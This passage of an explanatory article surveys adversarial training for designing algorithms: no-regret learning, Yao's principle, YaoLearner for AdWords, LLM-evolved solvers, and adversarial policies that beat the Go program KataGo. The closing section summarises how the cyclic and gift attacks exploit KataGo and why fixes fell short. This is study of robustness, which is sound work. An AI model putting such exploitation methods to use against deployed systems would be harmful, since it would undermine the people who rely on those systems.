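Over 10,000 rounds, Δ is about 0.012 with two rules and only 0.054 with a million. Methods whose regret shrinks to zero are called no-regret methods.

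Low regret leads to a good worst-case algorithm in four steps:

1. Take the average of the mixed strategies from all T rounds. On any instance, its ratio is the average of their ratios, so its worst ratio is at most the average of their worst ratios.
2. The adversary chose the worst instance in every round, so that average equals the average ratio recorded during play.
3. By the regret bound, the recorded average is at most Δ above what the best single rule would have averaged on the same instances.
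4. Those instances form a distribution, and no distribution can force the best rule above the value of the game. The average strategy's worst ratio is therefore at most the value plus Δ.

In the ski example, 10,000 rounds guarantee a ratio of at most about 1.345, compared with the ideal 1.333. Freund and Schapire also use this argument to prove von Neumann's theorem. No rule's average on the adversary's instances can be more than Δ below the value of the game. There are at most T of these instances, so a fairly short list can be almost as hard as the hardest distribution, even if the number of possible instances is enormous.

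The guarantee is for the average strategy, and the current strategy need not converge. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) notes that Freund and Schapire's result gives convergence to the value of the game, not to the equilibrium, and that an equilibrium may even repel the current strategy. To use the average, a designer can save the strategy from each round and draw one at random before each new instance. For neural networks this means storing many copies, because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their behaviour. Zuzic and colleagues describe a way to store only one strategy, the one from the round with the best worst-case ratio. The worst-case ratios average at most the value plus Δ across rounds, so at least one round has a ratio no higher than that.

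Step 2 is the reason the adversary must find a true best response. If it always sent four-day seasons, the skier would soon buy on day one nearly every time, and the recorded ratio would approach 1. The regret would be small, but the strategy's true worst ratio would be close to 2. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, the journal version of this work, stresses that the bound on the learner's loss holds for any opponent, so low regret is not evidence that the opponent is strong. Small errors by the adversary do little harm, though. If it always comes within 0.05 of the worst ratio, the guarantee weakens by at most 0.05.

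Zuzic and colleagues follow this scheme only loosely. There are far too many possible AdWords algorithms to give each a weight, so they represent the algorithm as a neural network and use gradient descent to improve it on the worst instance found. Freund and Schapire's proof doesn't cover that update.

### When the adversary anticipates a random choice

In Freund and Schapire's method, the adversary responds to the learner's probabilities over rules. Pokutta and Xu (2017) warn in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* that the guarantee breaks if the adversary instead responds to a single rule drawn from those probabilities, though the worst instance against one rule is often easier to find. They call an adversary anticipatory if its choice can depend on the learner's random draw in the current round.

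When the skier buys on day one with probability 1/3, an anticipatory adversary produces an average ratio of 5/3, as calculated above. A third of the seasons then last one day, and either fixed rule would have averaged 4/3 over the same sequence of seasons. The skier's regret is therefore 1/3 per round, however long play continues. In this small game, the weights would still settle near the right mixture, but only by luck.

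Pokutta and Xu give an example where the final answer is wrong. A decision-maker picks a point x in the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and an adversary picks a point u in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). The decision-maker wants a high payoff u₁x₁ + u₂x₂. Choosing (0, 0) guarantees a payoff of 0. No choice guarantees more, because the adversary can reverse the sign of the payoff by switching from (1, 1) to (−1, −1).

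They apply a method that Ben-Tal, Hazan and colleagues published in 2015. In each round, a no-regret algorithm draws u at random, and the decision-maker then chooses the best x for that u. The payoff is at least 1 every time, and the published theorem concluded that the average x guarantees a payoff of almost 1. But the average lies on the line between (0, 1) and (−2, −1), where the guaranteed payoff is never above −0.2. The mistake is the same, except that here the decision-maker does the anticipating.

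One remedy is for both players to use no-regret methods and move at the same time, so that each sees only the earlier rounds. The other is to let one player see its opponent's current choice, provided the opponent's method doesn't depend on a random draw. Freund and Schapire's method meets this condition if the program computes expected payoffs from the whole set of probabilities, but not if it plays a single row drawn from them. Zuzic and colleagues' networks output probabilities, and the training payoff is computed directly from these, so the adversary has no draw to anticipate.

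### A learned ski-rental strategy

Ski rental is a good test of this approach because the adversary's problem is easy. An instance is a price and a season length, and a program can try many lengths. Zuzic and colleagues trained one network to handle every price. They rescaled time so that the longest possible season has length 1, and expressed the price as the fraction of that season after which renting would have cost as much as buying. Given this fraction, the network outputs the probability that the skier has bought skis by each point in time.

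It builds this curve from 50 overlapping bell-shaped pieces, and training adjusts how much weight each piece gets. In each training step, the program picks a few prices at random, tries season lengths at intervals of 0.01, and updates the network on the combination with the worst ratio. There is no neural adversary and no training data. (The appendix also prints a formula for the cost of each fixed rule, min(k, B + x − 1) for buying at price B on day x of a k-day season. This is wrong when the season ends soon after the purchase. With a price of 2, for instance, buying on day one would cost only 1 in a one-day season. The description of the training setup gives the cost correctly.)

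Within a few minutes, the ratio converged to about 1.59, compared with the theoretical optimum of 1.582. The learned curves were also very close to the optimal ones for several prices and season lengths. Using only the costs and a search for bad seasons, the network found a randomised strategy whose ratio is well below the 2 that the best fixed rule approaches.

The experiment supports the theory in a setting where the main requirement, a true best response, nearly holds, because searching at intervals of 0.01 comes close to one. It doesn't prove a ratio of 1.59 for every case. Each bell-shaped piece has a standard deviation of 0.04, which is too wide to time a purchase well when the price is only one or two per cent of the cost of renting for the longest season. The experiment provides little evidence about problems like AdWords, where nobody can try all the instances.

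### Robust optimisation and generative adversarial networks

Robust optimisation only has to find the trainer's decision, because the perturbations aren't needed after training. Pokutta and Xu show that this allows weaker assumptions. If the loss is convex in the trainer's decision and both players use no-regret methods, the trainer's average decision is nearly optimal even when the adversary's average choice is meaningless. Deep networks don't meet the convexity condition, but letting the trainer randomise over decisions, as in the ski example, relaxes it.

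In the game between algorithms and instances, the adversary's answer limits how well any algorithm can do. If a skier's strategy guarantees a competitive ratio of 1.34 and a distribution of seasons forces every strategy to at least 1.33, the designer knows that hardly any improvement is possible. Bounded adversarial training has no comparable stopping point, because a trainer who reaches 75% robust accuracy can't tell from that result whether 80% is achievable.

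But both numbers must be proved. *Colombo* (2026) describes a research system that searches for better algorithms and harder instances by testing them against each other. It specifies that a guarantee for an algorithm must cover every allowed instance, and a claim of hardness must cover every allowed algorithm. Testing each side only against the other side's best candidates doesn't prove either claim.

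The training setup looks more like a generative adversarial network (GAN), which also trains two networks against each other. A generator produces artificial examples, such as photographs of faces, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Zuzic and colleagues point out some important differences.

A GAN's generator should reproduce the full variety of a fixed target, the real data. If it keeps producing the one face that best fools the discriminator, it has failed through mode collapse. In the algorithm game, however, the adversary should collapse onto the single worst instance in each round, as quickly as possible. The variety comes from the sequence of rounds, as when the skier's adversary sent one season at a time and still ended up with the right mixture.

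The two also differ once one side is perfect. If a GAN's generator matches the real data exactly, the discriminator can do no better than guess at random and has nothing left to learn. But if the algorithm is optimal, finding the instances that push it to its worst ratio may still be very hard.

Some related systems are designed to make the adversary produce varied instances. *MOSAIC* (2026) evolves a portfolio of specialist heuristics, each for a different kind of instance, and rewards the adversary for covering new kinds as well as for exposing weaknesses. In *ACEvo* (2025), the adversary writes programs that turn random numbers into instances. Each program defines a distribution over instances, so in game terms it is a mixed strategy.

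### Designing algorithms with the minimax theorem

Yao's principle is an equation, so it can also show that a good algorithm exists. Suppose that for every distribution over instances, a designer who knows the distribution can build an online algorithm whose expected cost is at most α times the expected optimum. Then a single randomised algorithm has an expected cost of at most α times the optimum on every instance. Kesselheim and colleagues observe that researchers have made little use of this direction, because the distribution may be arbitrarily complicated, with early arrivals giving clues about much later ones. They also give a proof for online problems with infinitely many possible instances and actions, which von Neumann's theorem for finite games doesn't cover directly.

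The paper's contribution is posterior matching, a rule for handling any distribution. At each step, the algorithm computes what the best solution in hindsight would do, averaged over all the futures still possible, and follows that average as closely as the problem allows.

In the AdWords example with two bidders, suppose A and B are equally likely to return for the second group of ads. The best solution in hindsight gives the first group to whichever bidder doesn't return. Averaged over the two futures, this solution gives each bidder half of the first group, so posterior matching produces the even split that earned 150 out of 200. Kesselheim and colleagues prove that for fractional matching, where the algorithm may divide each item among bidders, the rule always earns at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum on average, which is the best possible guarantee. They extend the result to more general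 allocation problems.

For ski rental, the best solution in hindsight buys skis if the season lasts long enough to justify the price. The rule therefore sets the probability of having bought by time t equal to the probability that the season will last long enough, given that it has lasted until t. Suppose renting costs 1 a day, buying costs 10, and seasons last either 4 or 30 days with equal probability. The skier buys at once with probability 1/2, and otherwise rents for four days and buys if the season continues. This costs 9.5 on average, compared with 7 for the best solution in hindsight.

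Kesselheim and colleagues improve the rule by adding a waiting period, chosen to suit the distribution, during which the skier only rents. In this example, it is best to wait out the four days, which lowers the average cost to 9. They prove that with a suitable waiting period the cost is at most e/(e − 1) times the optimum for every distribution of season lengths. By the minimax theorem, a randomised strategy with the same ratio must exist for seasons of unknown length. Karlin and colleagues had already constructed one.

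The method proves that an algorithm exists without providing it. Posterior matching needs to know the distribution, and a skier facing an adversary doesn't know it. In principle, no-regret play could build the algorithm from a finite list of instances. The adversary would keep weights on the instances, posterior matching would respond to each distribution, and the average of the responses would be the worst-case algorithm. For most problems, though, the list would be far too long. Kesselheim and colleagues leave open how to extract practical algorithms.

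Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, train practical algorithms for a game in which the adversary can react during the instance. A firm allocates limited stock to arriving customers. Before each arrival, the adversary sees the remaining stock and chooses the next customer's type. The firm sees that type before deciding what to offer. This models, for example, customers who turn to other products when their first choice sells out.

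The competitive ratio is not a useful measure here, because the firm's own decisions influence which customers arrive. The best solution in hindsight can therefore serve customers who would never have come if the firm had followed that solution. Wang and colleagues prove that for any target ratio above zero, there is an instance on which every online policy falls short of it. Instead, they maximise the revenue the firm can guarantee.

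They also want the current policy to converge, not just the average, because the current policy is the one a firm would deploy. To stop the two sides from cycling, they add a small reward for randomness, which gives the game a single equilibrium. For the version that stores a separate entry for every state, they prove that the current pair of policies approaches this equilibrium at a geometric rate, up to an error that depends on how accurately each step is computed.

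The method was tested on choosing which products to display and on deciding which orders to accept when they draw on shared capacity. On instances small enough to solve exactly, the learned policies guaranteed 99.90% and 99.93% of the highest possible revenue, compared with 93.5% and 75.0% for standard hand-designed methods. On larger instances, neural policies earned 3.39% and 71.25% more than those methods. These larger tests used separately trained adversaries, so each policy's true worst-case revenue could be lower than the revenue measured.

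## Training an algorithm on instances built from nothing

Zuzic and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other on a single desktop computer, one as the algorithm for AdWords and the other as its adversary. They called the system YaoLearner, after Yao's principle. They supplied the rules of AdWords and the payoff, but no training instances or hints about strategy.

AdWords makes a good test because theorists have already solved it. An algorithm that gives an ad to an advertiser who bids v and has r left in the budget collects the smaller of v and r. When bids are small relative to budgets, the MSVV algorithm, named after Mehta, Saberi, Vazirani and Vazirani, always earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible revenue, and no online algorithm can guarantee more. MSVV is a compromise between Greedy, which gives each ad to the highest bidder, and Balance, which gives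 it to the interested bidder with the most budget left.

### The two networks

The algorithm network processes one ad at a time. It scores each advertiser using six numbers: the advertiser's bid, remaining share of budget and total budget, and the sum of each of these over all advertisers. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The same small network scores every advertiser, so their order doesn't matter, and the trained network can handle any number of advertisers and ads.

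Gradient training needs a payoff that changes smoothly with the network's weights, but each ad goes entirely to one advertiser. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so the slope is zero. Zuzic and colleagues therefore let the algorithm divide each ad during training. Suppose A bids 1, B bids 0.8, and the network outputs 60% for A and 40% for B. The algorithm collects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and deducts 0.6 from A's budget and 0.32 from B's. A small shift towards A now changes the revenue slightly, so the slope is no longer zero. In tests, the algorithm gives the whole ad to one advertiser, drawn at random using the percentages as probabilities.

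The adversary network turns random noise into a full instance with 25 ads and 5 advertisers, or 125 bids. A program runs the algorithm on the instance ad by ad, and a linear programming solver finds the best possible revenue. To train the adversary, the program also estimates how that best revenue changes with each bid by solving a few slightly altered copies of the instance and comparing the results.

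### One round of training

The algorithm doesn't train directly on what the adversary has just produced. It trains on a store of past hard instances, which starts out with 100 tables of random bids. Each round has these steps:

1. Draw 100 instances from the store, find the one on which the algorithm has the lowest ratio, and adjust the algorithm's weights to raise that ratio. Do this four times.
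2. Have the adversary generate 100 instances from fresh noise, and adjust its weights to lower the algorithm's ratio on them. Do this four times.
3. After every hundredth round, take 100 new instances from the adversary and 100 old ones from the store, and add the worst of the 200 to the store.
4. Then reset the adversary's weights to random values.

Suppose the algorithm's ratio is 0.70 on a stored instance P and 0.66 on another, Q. The first step trains on Q, which has the lower ratio. If this raises the ratio on Q to 0.69 but lowers it on P to 0.68, the next step trains on P. Many such steps move the algorithm towards a compromise between hard instances, much as alternating short and long seasons moved the skier towards the right mixture.

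The program updates each adversary 400 times before resetting its weights, and the algorithm also changes 400 times in that period. The store lets the algorithm keep using an instance that took so long to find. It also limits the harm when the search fails, which Zuzic and colleagues say happens often. If the new adversary finds nothing worse than the old instances, the program adds another copy of an old one, and training draws that instance more often. Resetting the weights gives the search another chance to find a different weakness.

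The instances became harder as training went on. The algorithm learned from the early ones to prefer high bids. In most of the later ones, the number of high bidders fell over time, as it does in the hard instances that theorists use.

### Comparison with the optimal rule

Zuzic and colleagues tested the learned rule on two kinds of instance from the theory of AdWords. In both, every bid is 0 or 1, the total budget equals the number of ads, and an algorithm with perfect foresight would sell every ad. The table shows average revenue over 100 instances of each kind. The last column is for a network trained only on a mixture of the two.

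| Instances (ads × advertisers) | YaoLearner | MSVV | Greedy | Fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, 25 × 5 | 17.15 | 17.16 | 17.12 | 17.14 |
| Triangular, 100 × 5 | 68.64 | 68.65 | 69.44 | 65.98 |
| Triangular, 400 × 20 | 259.13 | 259.26 | 259.40 | – |
| Thick-z, 25 × 5 | 17.76 | 18.01 | 15.90 | 17.32 |
| Thick-z, 100 × 5 | 70.21 | 71.83 | 61.44 | 69.47 |
| Thick-z, 100 × 10 | 68.48 | 70.02 | 58.54 | – |
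| Thick-z, 400 × 20 | 260.48 | 277.02 | 221.21 | – |

The triangular instances hardly distinguish between the rules. All the advertisers bid on the first block of ads, and after each block one of them, chosen at random, stops bidding for good. The algorithm can't predict which one, so it loses on average an equal share of the remaining budget each time, however it has divided the spending. Any rule that sells an ad whenever it can therefore earns nearly the same. With 100 ads and five advertisers, no online algorithm can average more than about 68.7, so Greedy's 69.44 presumably reflects luck in the 100 instances drawn. Zuzic and colleagues' rule "strictly dominates" Greedy only on thick-z, although they claim this for the hard benchmarks in general.

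Greedy does poorly on thick-z instances. In one example, ten advertisers each have a budget of 10. Five of them are flexible and bid on all of the first 50 ads, while each of the other five bids on only one block of ten of those ads. The last 50 ads then arrive in blocks of ten, and a single flexible advertiser bids on each block. The algorithm should save the flexible advertisers' budgets for these later ads, but it has no information about which advertisers are flexible. Greedy breaks ties at random among the six bidders on each early ad, so it gives five-sixths of the early ads to flexible advertisers and earns about 58 in total. Balance favours bidders who have spent less, which raises the total to about 70.

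YaoLearner came within 1.4% of MSVV on thick-z instances of the size used in training. The shortfall grew to 2.2% with 100 ads and ten advertisers. With 400 ads and 20 advertisers it reached 6%, although the learned rule still earned 18% more than Greedy. This may be because three of the network's inputs are sums over all advertisers, and with 20 advertisers these sums are far larger than any in training.

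The learned rule also behaves much like MSVV. It was more likely to give the ad to the higher bidder when two advertisers had equal shares of their budgets left, and to the one with the larger share left when their bids were equal. Zuzic and colleagues then varied one advertiser's bid and remaining budget over 10,000 combinations, and the learned rule traded the two off roughly as MSVV does. These tests matter because a network could match MSVV's revenue on a few benchmarks with a different rule that fails elsewhere.

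### Training on instances chosen by experts

The fixed-training column follows the approach of Kong, Liaw and colleagues, who chose the hard instances themselves. The fixed-training network has an advantage in this comparison because it is tested on the same kinds of instances it was trained on, but YaoLearner still did slightly better on thick-z. With 100 ads, the fixed-training network's results also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 6 on both kinds of instance, compared with 0.2 for YaoLearner.

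The fixed-training network's main weakness was on easy instances. Zuzic and colleagues ran several rules on every instance YaoLearner had stored during training, in order. Greedy, MSVV and YaoLearner all did very well on the early instances, which were close to random, but the fixed-training network did worse on these than on the harder ones that came later. It had learned to handle two patterns of zeros and ones, and ordinary bids looked like neither. A competitive ratio has to hold for easy instances too, so a training set of only the hardest known cases can leave out the ones on which the network fails.

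### Why nobody could certify the ratio

These results don't prove a competitive ratio for the learned rule. With 25 ads, five advertisers and bids of only 0 or 1, there are 2¹²⁵ instances, or about 4 × 10³⁷, which is too many to check. Finding the worst one directly is a highly non-convex problem, and Zuzic and colleagues see no reason to think it tractable. Even a full check at this size wouldn't cover larger instances.

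The lowest ratio a search finds is only an upper limit on the true ratio. For YaoLearner, the lowest ratio found settled near 0.63. No algorithm can guarantee more than that on large instances, so either the learned rule is close to optimal or the search missed a worse instance.

To test the search, Zuzic and colleagues trained the adversary against rules whose worst cases are known. It brought Greedy's ratio down to 0.512 and MSVV's to 0.640, close to the theoretical values of 0.5 and 0.632. An adversary that can do this would probably have found any large, simple weakness in the learned rule. But Greedy and MSVV are short formulas, and a neural network may have odd weaknesses that they don't.

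This check was possible only because people had already solved AdWords. On an open problem, a designer who saw the ratio stop falling would have no known optimum to compare it with.

### Mixing in typical data

The drawback of worst-case training is clearest on data made to resemble real advertising. In these "power-law" instances, a few advertisers bid on many ads and have large budgets. Zuzic and colleagues set each budget to the amount Greedy would spend if budgets were unlimited, so Greedy is almost perfect by design. The table shows average ratios (higher is better) for networks trained with different shares of power-law instances.

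| Test instances | MSVV | Greedy | 100% power-law | 90% power-law | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law, 5 advertisers | 0.939 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.878 |
| Power-law, 10 advertisers | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.908 |
| Thick-z, 5 advertisers | 0.714 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.708 | 0.714 |
| Thick-z, 10 advertisers | 0.700 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.706 | 0.685 |

With five advertisers, the purely adversarial network scored 0.878 on power-law data, well below Greedy's 0.993 and also below MSVV's 0.939, even though MSVV is also designed for the worst case. A likely reason is that training always uses the instance with the lowest ratio. Once the network's ratio on ordinary instances is higher than that, it gets no training signal to improve on them.

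A small share of adversarial training fixed the weakness of the network trained only on power-law data. Using hard instances in 10% of the updates lowered performance by half a percentage point on power-law data with five advertisers and raised it by 8.6 points on thick-z. With ten advertisers, this mixed network outperformed the purely adversarial one on thick-z. A search engine choosing among these networks would have little reason to pick the purely adversarial one. However, thick-z is only one kind of hard instance, and an adversary trained against the mixed network might find a worse one.

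### A pricing problem with a known equilibrium

Du and colleagues trained a similar pair of networks on a problem whose smallest versions have an exact solution. A seller has a limited number of identical units, such as servers for rent, and each arriving customer wants one. The seller names a price without knowing the customer's budget, and the customer buys if the price is within budget. The seller aims to serve the customers with the highest budgets. The payoff is the gap between the total budget of the customers served and the best possible total, which the algorithm tries to minimize.

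The standard way to train a network on a sequence of decisions is reinforcement learning, which tries some actions and learns from the results. Du and colleagues instead calculate the effect of every possible price at each step. Suppose the seller has two units, and four customers with budgets of 1, 3, 3 and 3 are about to arrive. Selling to the first brings in 1 and uses up a unit that could have brought in 3. The update for any price this customer would accept is therefore 1 − 3 = −2, and the network learns to charge more. In their tests, this method converged faster than reinforcement learning and reached better solutions.

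The adversary network's update is cruder. For each budget the network could give a customer, a program computes the largest gap that later customers could cause. The program chooses those later customers knowing the prices the algorithm has already drawn at random, which a real adversary, who fixes the sequence in advance, couldn't see. Du and colleagues call the update a heuristic and rely on experiments to show that it works.

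They first tested each network separately against an opponent that used Freund and Schapire's multiplicative weights method. The algorithm network faced an adversary with 25 possible sequences of customers. Linear programming gave an equilibrium gap of 7.834, and the network's average gap settled around 8. The largest gap that any of the 25 sequences could cause was within 0.5 of the equilibrium value. The adversary network faced three fixed price sequences and reached a gap of about 4.33, compared with the exact value of 4.333.

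They then trained both networks together, with seven customers and three units. The gap approached the equilibrium value of 3.279 after about 80,000 training episodes, and the run took 20 minutes. This result is weaker evidence than the separate tests because two poor players can also produce the equilibrium value, as two people who always play rock do in rock-paper-scissors.

Larger versions have no exact solution to compare with. With 100 customers, Du and colleagues compared their network with four existing pricing rules by dividing the best possible total by the total each achieved, so a lower ratio is better. The network had the lowest ratio throughout, and when units were scarce its ratio was almost half those of the other rules. But the comparison favours the network. The sequences used to test it came from its own adversary network, which may have missed worse ones, while the researchers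 used known theory to construct bad sequences for the other rules. One of those rules is provably optimal when prices and budgets can take any value in a range, but this experiment allowed only ten values.

### Evolving solvers and instances as programs

More recent systems use language models to write both the solver and the instance generator as short programs. The search needs no gradients because the system runs and scores each program, keeps the good ones and prompts the model for variations. A program can also produce instances of any size, whereas YaoLearner's adversary always outputs 125 bids.

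*ACEvo* applies this to routing. For the travelling salesperson problem, it uses guided local search, which improves a route by small changes and, when it gets stuck, penalises some connections to force a different route. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes the solvers, which are the part of this method that rates how undesirable each connection is. It also writes the generators, which are programs that produce tables of distances between cities. The system keeps ten solvers and ten generators and runs for 20 rounds. In each round it tests all solvers on instances from all generators, then prompts the model to improve the solvers against the hardest instances and the generators against the current solvers. The model also comments on why each change helped or hurt, and the system includes these comments in later prompts.

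The table shows how much longer, in per cent, each method's routes were than the best known ones. In ReEvo and FunSearch, a language model also writes the solver, but without an adversary. KGLS is a human-designed guided local search.

| Solver | Standard, 500 cities | Hard, 500 cities | Standard, 1,000 cities | Hard, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 0.99 | 13.26 | 2.41 | 9.05 |
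| KGLS | 1.11 | 10.44 | 1.65 | 7.79 |
| ReEvo | 1.03 | 10.44 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Trained with adversary | 1.06 | 8.08 | 1.66 | 7.67 |

The generated instances are clearly harder for every solver. The solver trained with the adversary did best on them and lost almost no performance on standard instances, but its lead over KGLS shrank from 2.4 points at 500 cities to 0.1 at 1,000. The hard instances also come from the generator this solver trained against, while the other solvers had no prior exposure to similar instances.

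TSPLIB, a public collection of instances assembled long before these systems existed, is a fairer test. *ACEvo* states that its solver has the lowest gap on every TSPLIB instance tested, but the paper's own figures show it was best or tied for best on 56 of 63. It often had a clear lead on the larger instances, for example with a gap of 1.14% against ReEvo's 1.57% on a problem with 1,748 cities. Training against generated instances therefore seems to have helped on real ones too, though these results don't measure the worst case.

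*MOSAIC* assumes that no single heuristic is best on every kind of instance, so it collects specialists. It sorts instances into a grid by measurable features, such as the distribution of distances between cities. Each cell holds up to three instances, the heuristic that does best on them, and the language model's notes on what works there.

In each round, the system picks pairs of heuristics that do well in distant parts of the grid. For each pair, the model writes a program that alters instances. The system uses this program to evolve instances on which the first heuristic beats the second by as much as possible, then instances on which the second beats the first. It then uses a decision tree to find which features predict the winner. The model uses this comparison to write new heuristics, some combining the pair and others adapting an existing heuristic to a neglected part of the grid.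 A new heuristic replaces the current one in any nearby cell where it performs better. Finally, the system selects a few heuristics that complement each other, and a user can run them all and keep the best answer.

The test problems came from standard families, such as cities spread evenly or arranged in rings, and not from the system's own adversary. With GPT-5-nano as the language model and five heuristics per method, the system's routes were 5.03% longer than optimal for 50 cities and 10.96% longer for 200. The best competing system's routes were 5.51% and 14.05% longer. These gaps are larger than those on standard instances in the previous table because the heuristics build a route city by city and never revise it. All the methods had trained on 50 cities, and the system's advantage grew on larger problems. When packing a knapsack from 500 items, however, three evolved heuristics left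 a gap of 0.177%, which was larger than the 0.135% left by a simple handwritten greedy rule.

Both papers measured what happens without the adversary. In *ACEvo*, removing its feedback raised the solver's gap from 8.10% to 11.43%. In *MOSAIC*, keeping the instances fixed raised the average gap only from 9.57% to 10.24%, while removing the grid raised it to 13.12%. Much of the difference between the two adversary results probably comes from the tests, since *ACEvo* used adversarial instances, the kind on which an adversary helps most, and *MOSAIC* used standard ones.

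MOSAIC's adversary also found hard instances for methods it had no part in designing. With 50 cities and a limit of 5,000 evaluations, five traditional heuristics produced routes averaging 182% longer than optimal on its instances, compared with 148% on those from the best earlier generator. Its instances also covered a third more of the feature grid. The result depended on combining the model's ideas with repeated selection, since replacing the model's program with conventional random changes lowered the average to 150%, and asking the model for instances once, without evolving them, lowered it to 141%.

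### Finding bad instances for known heuristics

Nikoleit and colleagues use only the adversary's side of adversarial training. Their method, Co-FunSearch, leaves a well-known heuristic unchanged and looks for instances on which it performs badly. It first uses FunSearch, described earlier, to search through programs that print instances. People then simplify the best programs, remove parts that make no difference, and try to prove how badly the heuristic can perform on instances that follow the resulting pattern.

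This avoids the problem of certification, because a single bad instance shows that a heuristic can fail by that much, and anyone can check it by running the heuristic. The table shows how badly each heuristic or type of solution can do compared with the ideal. A higher number means a worse instance.

| Problem | Known before | Random changes | FunSearch | After human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
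| Knapsack | 2 | 1.93 | 646.92 | Grows faster than any polynomial |
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Nested clusters | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Gasoline | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

The bin-packing heuristic Best-Fit puts each arriving item into the fullest bin that has room for it. The adversary chooses the sizes, but the items arrive in random order. Suppose a bin holds 42, and there are six items of size 7 and seven of size 6. Two bins are enough, one for each size. But no mixture of the two sizes adds up to exactly 42, so if Best-Fit puts both sizes in the same bin, it will need a third. With larger numbers that follow the same pattern, Best-Fit almost always needs the third bin, and the ratio of bins used to the minimum needed approaches 3/2. An earlier proof shows that this ratio cannot exceed 1.7.

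In the worst previously known case for the knapsack method, an intermediate list was only about twice as long as the final one. The researchers took a pattern from FunSearch's program and replaced some of its numbers with powers of two until they could prove that the ratio of the two lengths grows faster than any polynomial in the number of items. The method's running time therefore has no polynomial bound in the sizes of the input and the final list.

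The clustering result shows that requiring small groups to fit inside larger ones, as in a family tree, can make the clustering worse by a factor close to the golden ratio, 1.618. The goal of the gasoline problem is to place fuel cans around a circular road so that a car needs the smallest possible tank. Researchers had conjectured that a certain rounding method never gives a tank more than twice the smallest possible size, even in a generalised version with several dimensions. The 4.65 is the ratio for a computed counterexample in three dimensions. The ratio kept rising as the instances grew, but nobody has proved how high it can go.

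When Nikoleit and colleagues started the search from the best known bin-packing instance, the score began high but soon stopped improving. When they started from a simple loop that generated a trivial instance, the score began low and kept improving. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, found slightly better instances than the larger GPT-4.1-mini, although its average attempt was worse. Only the best attempt matters in this kind of search, so varied attempts can be more useful than consistently good ones.

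Co-FunSearch failed on several other problems. It found no useful bound for a variant of the clustering problem that uses squared distances, and no interpretable improvement for Best-Fit when only large instances count. For Ward's method, a common way to build nested clusters, neither FunSearch nor random changes rediscovered the worst known instance from a trivial start. Starting from that instance, both searches made it slightly worse for the method, and random changes worsened it more than FunSearch did.

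## When the training adversary misses bad inputs

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the inputs its adversary finds, but a worst-case guarantee depends on the worst input that exists. Uesato and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the gap between the true worst loss and the worst loss the adversary finds, and training can widen this gap. Suppose a model has a loss of 10 on one input and 8 on another, and the adversary finds the first, so the gap is zero. If training cuts the loss on the first input to 1 without affecting the second, and the adversary keeps producing inputs like the first, the worst loss it finds falls from 10 to 1. The true worst loss falls only to 8, so the gap grows to 7.

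When the adversary may change an image only slightly, PGD runs from many starting points reach similar losses, which suggests a small gap between the worst damage the adversary finds and the worst possible. An adversary that constructs whole inputs can miss entire families of them, and for the learned AdWords rule nobody could measure how much it had missed. Freezing the finished model and training a new adversary against it can reveal a gap. If the new adversary does more damage than the old one, the gap is at least the difference between them.

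### Why Go should favour the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a tree search guided by a neural network. The amount of search is measured in visits, and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

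*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that loses to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even at ten million visits, it won 72%. In its "cyclic" attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. A person would avoid this by capturing the small group first.

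Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. They expected Go to favour the defender for several reasons. KataGo's average play is far above human level, while image classifiers and language models struggle to surpass people. The adversary can choose only from a limited set of legal moves each turn. The rules determine who wins, so no input has a doubtful label. Playing well against an attacker also doesn't inherently conflict with playing well in general. Finally, the first weakness to fix was simple enough to explain to a beginner.

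The attackers trained by playing against a frozen copy of the defender. They could run its network on any position to predict its replies during their own search, but they had no access to its weights or gradients. Training usually began against a defender using very few visits per move, and the number rose as the attacker improved. In the tests, every attacker used 600 visits.

Tseng and colleagues measured the computation used for an attack as a share of the computation used to train the defender. A program wins half its games against an identical copy, so an attacker with as much computation as the defender's training used could expect to win half the time by repeating that training. An attack that wins more often with much less computation therefore exploits a real weakness in the defender.

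### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found more examples. After a year, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of defender's compute |
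|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Second cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Second cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Third cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Third cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under that rule and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

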